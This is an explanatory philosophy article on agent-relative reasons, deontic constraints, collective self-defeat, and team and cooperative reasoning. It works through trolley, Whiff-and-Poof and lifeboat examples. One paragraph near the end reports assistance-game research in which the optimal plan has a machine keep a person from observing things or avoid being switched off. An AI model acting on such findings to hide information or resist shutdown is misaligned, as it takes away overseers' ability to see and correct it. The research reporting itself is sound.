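| Ought Vere to condemn Billy? | Onlooker | Doer | No, because both answers are about what Vere ought to do |
| Ought I to stop Vere? | Onlooker who could intervene | Doer | Yes, but Winch is asking about a different act |

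If both answers in the second row could be correct, the truth about Vere's duty would depend on who was judging him, which is the relativism Thomas wants to avoid. If Winch takes into account that Vere is the doer, he and Vere may agree. In the third row, Vere might be right to condemn Billy and Winch right to hide him, just as Jones and Smith might be right to help different boys. Neither Vere nor Winch would have to deny what the other thinks.

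Thomas notices a problem with the fictional example, which is that Winch cannot intervene in a novella, so he limits his solution to real cases in which both people could take either role. But the difficulty remains in those cases. Suppose either of two officers, Adams and Brook, could take charge of Billy's trial. Until one of them does, both are potential doers and have the same reasons. Once Adams takes charge, Brook is an onlooker. Brook can then ask what Adams ought to do, or what he himself ought to do about it, and these are the questions in the second and third rows.

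The distinction works better if the onlooker is judging an outcome and the doer is deciding on an act. Suppose Vere is right that many more people will die in a mutiny unless Billy hangs. An onlooker might correctly judge that the hanging would be the less bad outcome. A captain with the same values could agree, but still correctly conclude that he must not be the one to hang an innocent man, because as the doer he has a special reason that the onlooker lacks.

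But Solzhenitsyn's principle gives the doer an additional reason to refuse, and Vere, the doer, condemned Billy. If that reason is strong enough to make a difference, Winch would have been right to refuse in Vere's place, and Vere was wrong. If it is not, Vere may have been right, but Winch would have been wrong to refuse. Vere might say that refusing would have made him responsible for the deaths in the mutiny. But the mutineers would have done the killing, and the principle concerns the evil a person does himself, not the evil he fails to prevent.

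### Whether the doer's reason needs an explanation

Thomas asks why a person's reasons should depend on whether he is the doer, if the values are the same for everyone. He answers that seeing oneself as the potential author of an act gives one a different maxim, and he treats this as a basic fact. Regan asked Sen why Jones should act on the ranking relative to Jones. We can similarly ask Thomas why it should matter to me that I would be the one who did the act, if the result would be no worse.

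Every theory has to leave something unexplained, and it may be reasonable to stop here. Many people find it obvious that they have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. But someone who treats this as basic still has to say how strong the reason is, and Thomas does not. We can't tell from his account whether the visitor should shoot one captive to save nineteen, or whether saving a thousand would change the answer. Glover could accept that the reason exists and say that it is very weak.

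Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard trace rules against harming people to the relation between the person who acts and the victim. If the visitor shoots a captive, the captive can object to the visitor treating him this way. An onlooker has not treated the captive in any way. Thomas thinks this supports his emphasis on the doer, but he objects that Nagel and Korsgaard equate values with reasons. Korsgaard concludes that values are "inter-subjective", meaning roughly that they exist between people, rather than objective or subjective. Thomas thinks this underestimates how much we know about values, since we can know that an act was cruel.

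If the relation to the victim explains the doer's reason, though, that reason is no longer basic. It may also depend on a value that everyone shares, such as the importance of treating people as ends and not merely as means. The visitor and the onlooker could both accept this value, and it would require different things of them because only the visitor is holding a gun. Thomas leaves open whether the doer's special reason depends indirectly on values in this way. He also describes his article as "descriptive" ethics, which sets out how we already think, and he leaves for a later stage the question of whether we should revise that thinking, as Glover believes we should.

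## An onlooker to a killing that would prevent five others

Someone watching the visitor in the South American town, unable to intervene, has nothing to decide. He may still hope that the visitor will shoot the captive, or that he won't. Philosophers who write about such hopes often use a case like this. A trolley is speeding towards five people, each tied to the track by a different murderer. Nora can save them only by pressing a button that drops a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. The stranger will die, but his body will stop the trolley. Owen is watching from a hillside, too far away to do anything or make himself heard.

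Nora and Owen have the same values. They think five murders are much worse than one, but they also accept a deontic constraint against killing an innocent person. According to *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley 2013), the idea behind the constraint is that Nora has the same obligation as the murderers not to violate anyone, and preventing their violations would not justify hers. So Nora ought not to press the button, and Owen agrees. What should he hope she does?

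We can hope for something without thinking it right. A reader of Richard Yetter Chappell's *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) imagined two teenagers who recklessly throw a rock around and injure a woman. Her injury keeps her from gathering food near a cave where she would have caught a virus from bats and infected her whole tribe. The boys acted wrongly, but anyone who knew the whole story would prefer that they had thrown the rock. Chappell replied that nobody could have foreseen this effect, whereas Nora knows what the button does. If Owen hopes she presses it, he hopes for a wrong act because of the same result that would tempt her to do it.

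### Hoping that she breaks the rule

The traditional answer is that Owen may prefer that the killing happen. The constraint forbids each person to kill, and Owen is not killing anyone. He can compare one death with five, and the constraint gives him no reason to prefer five deaths. Chappell calls this view "quiet" deontology, because only the person who would do the killing has a reason to care about the constraint.

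Thomas Nagel's explanation of constraints in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) fits this answer. He imagines that you have a car accident on a lonely road and your friends are badly hurt. The only person nearby is an old woman looking after her grandchild. She panics and locks herself in the bathroom, and you could get her car keys by twisting the child's arm until she gives in. If you do, you are aiming at the child's pain. The child's cry that it hurts gives you a reason to stop, but for your purposes it is a reason to continue, and if it didn't hurt you would have to twist harder. Nagel thinks that the outcome would be better if you twisted the child's arm, but that you would have done something worse.

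Nora would be in much the same position toward the stranger. She needs the trolley to hit him, and if he rolled clear, she would have to want him back on the track. Owen is not directing any action of his toward harming the stranger, so he lacks Nora's special reason. If he considers only the outcome, he will presumably hope that she presses the button. Thomas's distinction between values and reasons allows the same answer.

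In "The Reasons We Can Share" (1993), Christine Korsgaard thought Nagel had left out the victim's complaint. If the reason not to twist the child's arm belonged only to the person twisting it, the child would have no standing to demand that he act on that reason. She therefore traced the constraint to a reason that they share.

On Korsgaard's account, it is less clear what Owen should hope. He is not involved in what happens between Nora and the stranger, so he might be free to hope for fewer deaths. But he can understand the stranger's objection and would make it on the stranger's behalf if he could. It would be strange to make that objection while hoping Nora ignored it. Korsgaard also denies that reasons are fundamentally reasons to bring about good outcomes, so her account of the constraint does not by itself rank the two outcomes for an onlooker.

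### Setiya's argument for a shared hope

Kieran Setiya argued in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018) that Owen should hope Nora does not press the button. He thinks that, in general, if you should not harm one person in a way that benefits others, you should not want anyone else to do it either. His evidence is what people who accept constraints would say about such cases. Suppose you hear that a surgeon is thinking of killing a healthy patient and using his organs to save five others. Most people who think this would be murder do not secretly hope that she does it.

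In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Chappell, who rejects constraints, agrees that those who accept them should take this view. He imagines an onlooker who shouts "Push!" to someone deciding whether to kill one person to save five. Owen's silent hope separates the two questions better, because shouting encourages the killing and might be wrong for that reason. Many people will also find the hope less shocking.

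The words "in general" allow exceptions. Chappell suggests that an onlooker whose own child was tied to the track might properly hope for the killing. Jones could then hope that Nora presses the button to save Tommy, while Owen, who knows none of the victims, hopes that she does not.

If Setiya is right, doer and onlooker are back together, because both should prefer five ordinary killings to one killing that prevents them. This preference does not mention either of them. Setiya used this to question a standard way of dividing moral theories. As Chappell reports in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), he defines consequentialism by two claims:

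- Among the acts available to you, you should do one whose consequences you should prefer to all the rest.
- Which consequences you should prefer does not depend on any description that refers to you.

Nora can accept both claims and still not press the button, so even a consequentialist with agent-neutral preferences need not kill one person to save five under this definition. Chappell thinks this is a bad definition, but the question about Owen's hopes remains whatever we call the theory.

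The shared preference needs explaining, since it favours more killings over fewer. Setiya, in a passage quoted in Chappell's *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), asks us to follow the events in order. If five people will die unless someone saves them by killing a stranger, Setiya argues, that situation is already as bad as one in which they will simply die: "Ethically speaking, the damage has been done." When Nora presses the button, she adds another victim, so things get worse.

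Chappell objected that such killings would have to be extraordinarily bad. Suppose five other people are each about to kill someone to prevent five murders, and Nora can stop all of them by killing the stranger. The constraint still forbids her to do it. On Setiya's view, her killing would then have to be worse than five preventive killings, each of which is worse than five ordinary killings. So it would be worse than 25 ordinary killings, and we could continue the series indefinitely. Yet killing someone to help others does not seem worse than killing him for fun.

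In a reply posted below the essay, someone who appears to be Setiya says that these results sound odd only because we assume the badness of an outcome is built up from the badness of its parts. He thinks that if we instead ask what an onlooker should prefer in each case, the answers are as plausible as the constraint itself. This is a fair reply to the argument from arithmetic, since someone who feels sure that Nora must not kill to stop five preventive killings has no obvious reason to want her to do it.

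Others doubt that the constraint could consist in a shared preference. In *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021), Cox and Hammerton accept that in cases like these, others should plausibly prefer that a person do what she is required to do. But they argue that Setiya's theory fails to capture some features of constraints, and in one case they derive the agent's neutral reason from an agent-relative one. Similarly, Owen's reason for hoping that Nora refrains could be that it would be wrong for her to press the button. His hope would then depend on her constraint and could not explain it.

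Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, considers a version of the agent-neutral reading on which everyone should give priority to minimising killings committed to prevent other killings, and finds it deeply implausible. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, keeps value agent-neutral but still gives the doer's position a role, because he thinks a constraint depends on how an outcome looks from the first-person perspective. Nora can think "I kill him", while Owen can only think "she kills him", just as only one of Perry's hikers could think "the bear will attack me".

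### When the killing fails

Chappell's main argument starts after Nora has pressed the button, when the stranger is falling and nobody can save him. Surely Owen should now hope very strongly that the body stops the trolley, since otherwise five more people will die for nothing. Chappell argues that this hope is inconsistent with preferring that Nora had not pressed the button.

He compares four outcomes, which look like this in Nora's case:

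| Outcome | What Nora does | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Leaves the button alone | The five |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills the stranger to save the five, and succeeds | The stranger |
| Failed Prevention | Kills the stranger to save the five, and fails | All six |
| Six Killings | Kills the stranger for fun | All six |

The published version, "Preference and Prevention", appeared in the first issue of Free & Equal, a journal that opened in September 2024. Chappell sets out its proof in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*. He says that one outcome is "vastly" preferable to another if we should prefer it more strongly than we should prefer that there be one ordinary murder fewer. Applied to Nora, the proof runs:

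1. Nora violates an important deontic constraint in One Killing to Prevent Five, and ought instead to allow Five Killings.
2. If someone can bring about either of two outcomes, and only one of them would be wrong because it violates such a constraint, an impartial onlooker may prefer the other.
3. So Owen may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
4. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention.
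5. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings.
6. So Owen may vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings.
7. But he may not, because they differ by one ordinary murder.

If each ordinary murder counts as −1, Five Killings scores −5 and Six Killings scores −6. If Owen prefers Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five, he must score the latter below −5, say at −5.2. Failed Prevention cannot score below −6, since Nora meant well. The difference between success and failure is then at most 0.8, so Owen would care less about whether the trolley kills five more people than he should about one ordinary murder.

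The problem arises with other numbers of victims too. Dougherty (2013) discusses a case in which the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. If you kill the third and the mafia shoot the other two anyway, that should matter more than one ordinary murder, but by the same reasoning the difference is less than 1. With a thousand victims, the difference would still be less than 1. Someone who thinks Nora may kill to save a thousand people avoids the absurd result in that case, because step 1 no longer holds, but still faces it in any case where they think the constraint applies.

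Step 2 needs only a weak assumption. Chappell's 2021 draft assumed that onlookers *should* prefer that people respect constraints, but the later proof assumes only that they *may*. Making Owen exactly indifferent between Five Killings and One Killing to Prevent Five does not avoid the conflict, because both would then score −5 and the difference between success and failure could be no more than 1. Having no preference would avoid the conflict only if Owen said that the two outcomes cannot be compared at all.

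One reader of the draft objected that Nora's act is equally wrong whether or not the trolley stops. Chappell can agree, because he is asking which course of events we should prefer, not which act is worse. A drunk driver who narrowly misses a child may be as much to blame as one who hits her, but we should still hope a drunk driver misses.

### Ways of keeping the constraint

Setiya could draw on his explanation to reply that if the damage was done when the murderers tied their victims to the track, perhaps it does matter less whether Nora's attempt succeeds. But then Owen should watch the trolley approach the stranger's body with only moderate concern for the five people behind it. Chappell is right that this is hard to accept. A constraint against killing is attractive partly because killing is so serious, and the five victims could reasonably complain if their deaths counted for less than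 one ordinary murder.

Someone could also reject step 5 and say that Failed Prevention is much worse than Six Killings. For success to be better than failure by 5 units, Failed Prevention would have to score −10.2. Nora does use the stranger as a means, which she would not do in the same way if she killed him for fun. But on this view, if Owen knew that the body would not stop the trolley, he would have to hope that Nora was a sadist rather than someone trying to save five lives.

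A defender of the shared hope might question Chappell's assumption that we prefer one act to another if and only if we prefer the world containing it. Perhaps Owen wants Nora to leave the button alone because he sides with the stranger against what she would do to him, not because he ranks whole outcomes. Once the stranger is falling, there is nothing left to oppose, and Owen can hope that the five survive. Many people would feel this way, but that does not yet answer Chappell. Owen can think about all four outcomes before Nora acts, and if he then hopes for One Killing to Prevent Five over Five Killings, he has gone back to the traditional view. If he has no such hope, he still has to explain how his attitudes fit together.

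Most deontologists seem to prefer the traditional view, quiet deontology. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell says that, apart from Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon, he thinks every deontologist who gave him feedback on the paper ended up endorsing it. One journal rejected the paper as uninteresting on the grounds that all contemporary deontologists obviously held the quiet view. People who comment on a paper are not a representative sample, but this suggests that many defenders of constraints never expected onlookers to share the doer's preference.

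Chappell thinks their view has serious drawbacks. If Nora refuses to kill because the stranger has an inviolable dignity, it seems unprincipled for Owen to hope that she violates it. If she refuses only because she would be the killer, she is open to Glover's charge that she cares too much about keeping her hands clean. A perfectly informed onlooker would also often have to wish that people did what they ought not to do. Chappell calls this a "lamentable" morality, because someone who accepts it should not want others to follow it successfully.

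The quiet view has these drawbacks, but it need not make Owen callous. He can hope that the five survive, be horrified by the only way they can survive, and think afterwards that Nora owed the stranger something she did not give him. Many people have similarly mixed feelings about wartime bombings that they believe were both wrong and decisive. But Owen cannot say that, all things considered, he wants Nora to do as she ought.

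Chappell draws practical conclusions from this. He imagines one utilitarian and several quiet deontologists voting on whether a robot should push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. The robot will push if a majority of votes are in favour. He thinks the deontologists should abstain and let the utilitarian's vote decide, because they want the robot to push and object only to helping it. He also thinks quiet deontologists should stop opposing policies such as a market in kidneys when those policies would do more good.

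A reader of Chappell's summary replied that quiet deontologists may have good reason to argue against consequentialism in public. Outside stylised examples, violating someone's rights seldom does more good than harm, and people who think they have found an exception are often mistaken. Chappell broadly agreed but doubted that this justifies opposing the policies he has in mind. A quiet deontologist could also think she owes her vote to the man in front of the robot. She would then vote to protect him while hoping to lose, which is consistent but uncomfortable.

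### What Nora and Owen have to share

Although the main views are in dispute, each gives a single answer to whether Nora ought to press the button, and that answer is the same for her and for Owen.

| View | Ought Nora to press the button? | What should Nora prefer that she do? | What should Owen prefer that she do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise killings, whoever commits them | Yes | Press it | Press it |
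| Quiet deontology | No | Leave it alone | Press it |
| Setiya's view | No | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |

If we should minimise killings, or if Setiya is right, shared values require both shared verdicts and shared hopes, provided neither person has a child on the track. Under quiet deontology, they require only shared verdicts. Sen's evaluator-relative value could have the same result, since the stranger's death would be especially bad relative to Nora but not relative to Owen. A more permissive view would let Owen prefer either outcome, so two onlookers with the same values could hope for different things. Chappell's argument, if it succeeds, rules out any view on which an impartial onlooker may prefer that Nora obey the constraint. None of this makes Winch and Vere both right, because they differ over a verdict.

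The difference between verdicts and hopes also affects whom people should want to act for them. Suppose Nora has to leave and someone else will take over the button. If Owen is a quiet deontologist, a replacement who shares his values will leave it alone, as Owen would. He should hope the button goes to someone who does not share his values, such as a utilitarian. But if he could choose the replacement, picking a utilitarian so that she would kill the stranger might itself violate the constraint. He would then have to hope someone else made the choice.

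## Two people who each act rightly and together do badly

The outcome depended on Nora's choice alone. When it depends on the choices of two people, each may do what they ought to do, and yet both may prefer what would have happened if neither had done so.

Suppose Jones and Smith both follow the rule that a father counts a benefit to his own son double. Jones can give his son Tommy 2 units of benefit or give John 3. Smith can give his son John 2 units or give Tommy 3. The fathers can't communicate, and neither can affect what the other does.

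| | Smith helps John | Smith helps Tommy |
|---|---|---|
| **Jones helps Tommy** | Tommy 2, John 2 | Tommy 5, John 0 |
| **Jones helps John** | Tommy 0, John 5 | Tommy 3, John 3 |

Whatever Smith does, Jones scores helping Tommy at 4 and helping John at 3, so he ought to help Tommy. By the same reasoning, Smith ought to help John, and each boy gets 2 units. If each father had helped the other's son, each boy would have got 3, and both fathers would have preferred that. Jones scores the top-left outcome at 6 (twice Tommy's 2, plus John's 2) and the bottom-right one at 9, and Smith gives them the same scores.

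The case has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent. If each father gives his own son's good double weight, they face this problem whenever each can do more good for the other's son than for his own, but less than twice as much. Fathers who gave both sons' good equal weight would not face it, since each would help the other's son.

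### Regan's two complaints

Regan used a case like this, without numbers, against Sen's evaluator relativity. In his other arguments, he had asked whether a ranking relative to Jones could explain why Jones's act was right. Here he considered what happens when people act on such rankings.

He contrasts two kinds of moral theory. A theory of rights and duties leaves each person some room to act as he likes, so people's projects may conflict without anything having gone wrong. A theory based on the good sets an aim for everything a person does. If everyone has the same aim, such a theory at least requires harmony. Sen's version still requires people always to pursue the good, but it assigns Jones and Smith different goods, so it can require them to work against each other.

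The complaint is weaker against parents who think they are permitted, but not required, to favour their own children. Jones could then help John without doing anything wrong, and no rule would require the two fathers to produce the worse result.

Regan also argues that evaluator relativity makes honest moral advice impossible. Suppose only Jones can help, and he asks Smith which boy to choose. Smith knows that by their shared rule Jones ought to help Tommy. But giving advice is also an act, and telling Jones to help John has the best results relative to Smith. The rule therefore requires Smith to recommend what he knows would be wrong for Jones to do.

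Smith also has a reason to misreport the facts. If Tommy stands to gain 2 units, Jones will help John only if he thinks John would gain more than 4. John would actually gain 3, so Smith should say 5. Jones therefore has to ask whether Smith is being truthful, even though they follow the same rule, word for word, whereas Jill had only to ask whether Anna was well informed, because they shared an aim.

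A defender of Sen might reply that a shared ranking can also require insincere advice. If I know that you always do the opposite of what I say, I may have to recommend the wrong act to get you to do the right one. Regan answers that I would still be trying to get you to do the right thing, whereas Smith is trying to get Jones to do the wrong thing. The defender could instead add a separate duty to be sincere. Regan thinks the defender would then be conceding that relative value is a poor basis for a complete theory. Regan also thinks the duty would not be enough, because advice is only one way of influencing people. Smith would have a similar reason to hide Jones's car keys if Jones needed the car to reach Tommy.

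Both problems arise because each father aims for his son to be helped, no matter who does it. If the rule only required each father to help his son himself, Smith would have no reason to mislead Jones. But Derek Parfit showed that a dilemma can arise even when people care about what they themselves do.

### Parfit's revision

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives each of them will be worse achieved than if none of them had followed it. The fathers' rule fits this definition. In another of his cases, each parent wants to benefit his child himself, and can either do this a little or help the other parent benefit his own child more. For example, Jones might have to choose between spending an hour on Saturday teaching Tommy to swim and doing a job for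 Smith that would give Smith two free hours with John on Sunday. Smith has the same choice. If each spends Saturday with his own son, each boy gets one hour of teaching instead of two.

Parfit admits that such cases seldom involve just two people, because one person's choice usually affects what the other does later, but they are common when many people are involved. One of his examples is overfishing. Suppose ten fathers fish the same bay. A father who limits his catch has 4 fewer units of food for his own children, but the larger stock of fish later gives every family's children, including his own, 1 more unit.

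| Fathers who limit their catch | Net effect on the children of each father who does | Net effect on the children of each father who does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 5 | +1 | +5 |
| 10 | +6 | – |

When a father holds back, his own children lose 3 units, however many other fathers hold back too. If every father does what is best for his own children, nobody holds back, and each family's children miss out on 6 units. The same can happen when lawyers put their clients first or governments put their citizens first.

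Parfit proposes revising the part of common-sense morality that tells people to give priority to their own children, clients or fellow-citizens. Where this part is self-defeating, he says, we should all ideally do what would better achieve each person's aims. Since some people will not do this, he adds a rule for individuals. Let *k* be the smallest number of contributors at which each contributor's children do better than if nobody contributed. A parent ought to contribute if he believes that at least *k* people will. In the fishing example, *k* is 5.

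Parfit does not think parents should always be disposed to act this way. Suppose you and I each have four children in mortal danger, and each of us can save either one of our own or three of the other's. If we love our children, we may be unable to let one of them die to save three strangers. In that case we will save two children between us instead of six. Parfit accepts this worse outcome as a consequence of loving our children, but a father who fishes can love his children and still limit his catch.

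One might defend the old rule by saying that each father does what it requires of him. A believer in self-interest can say something similar about the prisoner's dilemma, since a theory of individual rationality need not imply that people who follow it will do well together. Parfit thinks most moral theories cannot use this defence, because on most views morality is about how we should *all* act. He adds that if the fathers could talk, their own rule would require each to promise to help the other's son if the other promised the same. In that sense, he says, common-sense morality itself supports the revision. This shows that a good father would want such an agreement, but it is less clear that he ought to act as if he had made one when he has not.

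In *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (2020), Hammerton lists several critics, including Arthur Kuflik and Kieran Setiya, who argued that the revision is unnecessary because common-sense morality already contains rules or assumptions that prevent these cases. He notes that Parfit conceded a good deal to some of them in 1986.

The problem also affects deontic constraints when a consequentialist builds them into rankings relative to each person. Hammerton discusses a case from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau. Without a drug, Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children. Each has one dose, which prevents one killing if they take it themselves and two if they give it to the other. If each must above all minimise their own killings, each will take their own dose and kill two children, although each would have killed only one if they had treated each other.

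Hammerton proposes putting Parfit's revision into the rankings. In the case of the two fathers, Jones should then rank the outcome in which each boy gets 3 above all the others, even the one in which Tommy gets 5 and John gets nothing. Hammerton answers the charge that this change is ad hoc partly by repeating Parfit's claim that moral theories have neglected what people do together.

Parfit's revision makes it right for Jones to help John if Smith will help Tommy. But if Smith is going to help John, Jones still ought to help Tommy. So if each father expects the other to help his own son, each will help his own, and neither will break the revised rule. The fishermen may fail in the same way if each believes that fewer than five will hold back. The revision lets people reach the better result without doing wrong, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

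### Whiff and Poof

People can fail in this way even if they shared a single aim from the start. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines a world with only two moral agents, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or not. Neither can influence the other. The numbers give the value of the outcome by the standard both agents share.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
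| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

According to act-utilitarianism, an act is right if the person could not have produced better consequences by acting differently in the circumstances, which include what other people do. If Poof does not push, Whiff can produce 6 by not pushing or 0 by pushing, so he ought not to push. The same is true of Poof if Whiff does not push. When neither pushes, both have acted rightly, but they have produced 6 when they could have produced 10 by both pushing.

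Whiff and Poof differ from the fathers because they also both act rightly if both push. Whenever people share an aim, each acts rightly in the best pattern of acts open to the group, because if any member could have done better by acting differently, that change would have produced a still better pattern. A shared aim therefore never rules out the best joint result, as the fathers' original rule did. But people who share an aim can also each act rightly and produce a worse result. Regan thinks this can happen when people pay taxes, save resources in a shortage or keep off the grass.

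Many readers will feel that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. J. L. Mackie thought that rational people of goodwill who understood the situation would do so, since they were on the same side. Regan agrees that this is obvious but replies that act-utilitarianism does not explain why. Under act-utilitarianism, Whiff should respond to what Poof actually does, and if Poof has not pushed his button, Whiff would do harm by pushing.

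Whiff might reason that, because their situations are exactly alike, they must do the same thing, and that it is better for both to push. Regan tests this reasoning by changing the numbers. The outcome is now worth 3 if both push, 4 if only one pushes, and 0 if neither does. Both pushing is better than neither pushing, but it would be better still if only one pushed.

Another suggestion, which Regan attributes to Peter Singer and others, is that people should count their share of what a group achieves, not only the difference their own act makes. Regan gives two cases with a hundred people in which a benefit requires at least sixty participants and anyone who stays out can do 1 unit of good elsewhere. In the first, the benefit is worth 110 units and ninety-nine people have already joined. The last person's share would be 1.1 units, so on this view he should join, although his help would add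 nothing. In the second, the benefit is worth 50 units and fifty-nine people have joined. The next person's share would be 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83 units, so he should stay out, although joining would secure all 50.

If Whiff does not know what Poof will do, he can calculate expected values, as Jill did with the drugs. Let *p* be the probability that Poof pushes. Pushing is worth 10*p* and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *p*), so Whiff should push if *p* is greater than 0.375. But the right value of *p* depends on what Poof thinks Whiff will do. Each will do what they expect the other to do, and their values and their knowledge of the buttons don't settle whether both will push or neither will.

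### Two lifeboats and a broken radio

Whiff and Poof know the same things, but in many organisations people who want the same result see different parts of the situation. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of such groups in the 1950s. *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (Marschak and Radner 1958) is an early draft of part of the book they published in 1972. According to Radner (2018), the members of a team share interests and beliefs, but they control different decisions and may base them on different information. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, point out that nobody has to give team members an incentive to cooperate. They can still do badly because it is difficult or impossible to tell each other what they have seen.

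For this reason, team theorists start by asking which combination of decision rules the team should adopt before anyone observes anything, rather than what a member should do after she has seen something. A decision rule specifies what a member will do for each thing she might observe.

Suppose a bay has two lifeboat stations, one at its north end and one at its south end. A ship is in distress, and the radio link between the stations is broken. Each crew can see whether the sea off its own station is calm or rough. The two are equally likely at each station, independently of conditions at the other. The rescue is worth 16 units if one boat goes and 22 if both go. The danger to the crew reduces this value by 2 units for each boat sent into a calm sea and 8 for each boat sent into a rough one.

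A crew that always goes out lowers a plan's expected value by 5 units. A crew that goes out only in a calm sea lowers it by 1 unit, since that crew goes out half the time. The table gives the expected value of the main plans.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| One crew always goes, the other goes only if its sea is calm | 16 + (½ × 6) − 5 − 1 = 13 |
| Both always go | 22 − 5 − 5 = 12 |
| Each goes only if its own sea is calm | (¼ × 22) + (½ × 16) − 1 − 1 = 11.5 |
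| One always goes, the other never does | 16 − 5 = 11 |
| One goes only if its sea is calm, the other never does | (½ × 16) − 1 = 7 |

So the crews should follow different rules, even though they have the same values, boats and chance of bad weather. When the sea is rough at both stations, one crew should go out and the other should stay in.

If the crews had to follow identical rules, the best they could do would be 12, or 12.4 if each used a private lottery to go out in rough seas three times in five. They can reach 13 without giving up universalizability, because both can accept the rule "do your part in the best plan the team has agreed on". This may still seem to conflict with Sidgwick's principle, since "you are at the north end" is not much of a reason to face a rough sea. But the crews only need some way of deciding who gets which part, and they could just as well toss a coin before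 the season starts.

If the crews repaired the radio, both would go out when both seas were calm, only the crew with the calm sea would go when the weather differed, and only one crew would go when both seas were rough. That plan has an expected value of 13.5, so the radio is worth up to half a unit per emergency. Without it, when the crew that always goes out has a rough sea, it cannot tell whether it should stay in. If the other sea is calm, the other boat will go, and sending a second boat gains 6 units but loses 8. If the other sea is rough too, nobody else will go.

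With two possible observations and two possible acts, each crew has four possible rules, which makes 16 plans. With ten possible observations, each crew would have 1,024 rules, and there would be more than a million plans. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* shows by an example how a standard mathematical technique can find the best rules for some teams.

Computer scientists have used a similar model for a machine and its user. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. They showed that the action that would be best if she were alone may be a poor choice, because another action could teach the robot more about what she wants.

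In that model, both could see the state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Scott Emmons and colleagues later analysed games in which each sees something the other does not. They proved that the best joint plan sometimes requires the machine to keep the person from observing something, even if she plays her part perfectly. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Andrew Garber and colleagues found that the best plan may also have the machine avoid being switched off when it has information the person lacks. Letting the two communicate a little can make the machine defer to her less often. All these results assume that the machine's payoff is exactly the same as the person's, which nobody can take for granted in practice.

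### Finding out who will cooperate

Unlike the lifeboat crews, who could agree on a plan beforehand, Whiff and Poof have no agreement, so Regan tried to build cooperation into what morality requires of each of them. On his theory, cooperative utilitarianism, each person should first be willing to cooperate and find out who else is willing and able to. He should then find out how the non-cooperators will behave, work out the best plan for the cooperators given that behaviour, and do his part in it.

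If Whiff and Poof both follow this theory, they recognise each other as cooperators, see that the best plan is for both to push, and push. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* also considers the case where Poof is not a cooperator and has decided on other grounds not to push. Whiff should then recognise that Poof will not cooperate and choose the best remaining option, which is not to push.

Regan calls a theory adaptable if the people who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proved that no theory can be adaptable if it tells people only which acts to do. The button example shows why, if we assume that a person can satisfy the theory whatever others do. Suppose Poof does not push. The theory has to let Whiff not push, because pushing would produce 0 and Whiff might be the only person satisfying it. For the same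 reason, it has to let Poof not push if Whiff does not. But then both can satisfy the theory by not pushing, and together they produce 6 instead of 10. To rule this out, satisfying the theory has to depend partly on how people reached their decisions. If Whiff left his button alone without finding out whether Poof would cooperate, he did not satisfy cooperative utilitarianism, even if his act was the best response to Poof's.

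In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) makes a related criticism of act-utilitarianism. What I can achieve often depends on what other people do, which depends partly on what they think they ought to do. So moral guidance must cover more than how each of us should react to the world as we find it. Regan similarly complained that an act-utilitarian treats other people's behaviour like the winds and the tides.

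Regan's own theory has difficulties, some of which he discusses at length. To count Poof as a cooperator, Whiff has to know that Poof is willing, understands the situation, and correctly recognises other cooperators, including Whiff. But Poof can recognise Whiff only if Whiff recognises him. Regan worked out a detailed procedure to show that this need not be circular or endless. He also says that he is mainly interested in theory, and that people would need rules of thumb in practice.

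The theory also considers only the results of the acts people choose, and ignores any other effects of deciding in the way it requires. If the lifeboat crews spent an hour establishing that each was willing to cooperate, the ship might sink before they left. Regan admits this defect but thinks it damages his case only slightly, though it could matter a great deal in an emergency.

Cooperative utilitarianism also assumes that the cooperators agree on which result is best. Jones and Smith disagree, because Jones thinks the best result is for Tommy to get 5 and John to get nothing. They would first need something like Parfit's revision.

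### Asking "What should we do?"

The economist Michael Bacharach's posthumous *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006) discusses a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose Hi or Lo, and both gain if they match, but they gain more by matching on Hi. The case of Whiff and Poof is such a game. Under standard game theory, each player should choose whichever option he expects the other to choose, so the theory cannot explain why choosing Lo seems so foolish.

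Bacharach thought that people often reason as members of a team. Each asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what he will do?", finds the best combination of acts, and does his part. Whiff and Poof need to reason this way. Making them more altruistic would not have helped, because they already want exactly the same thing.

He also allowed for people who do not reason this way. Suppose each player reasons as a team member with probability *w*, and otherwise does not push. If team reasoners push, the expected value is 10*w*² + 6(1 − *w*)², because the result is 10 when both players are team reasoners, 6 when neither is, and 0 when only one is. If they do not push, it is 6. They should therefore push only if *w* is greater than 0.75. At 0.6 none of them should push, because too many would be pushing alone. Yet a player who knew that every other team reasoner would push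 should push too, since the chance that the other player pushes would be 60 per cent, above the threshold of 37.5 per cent.

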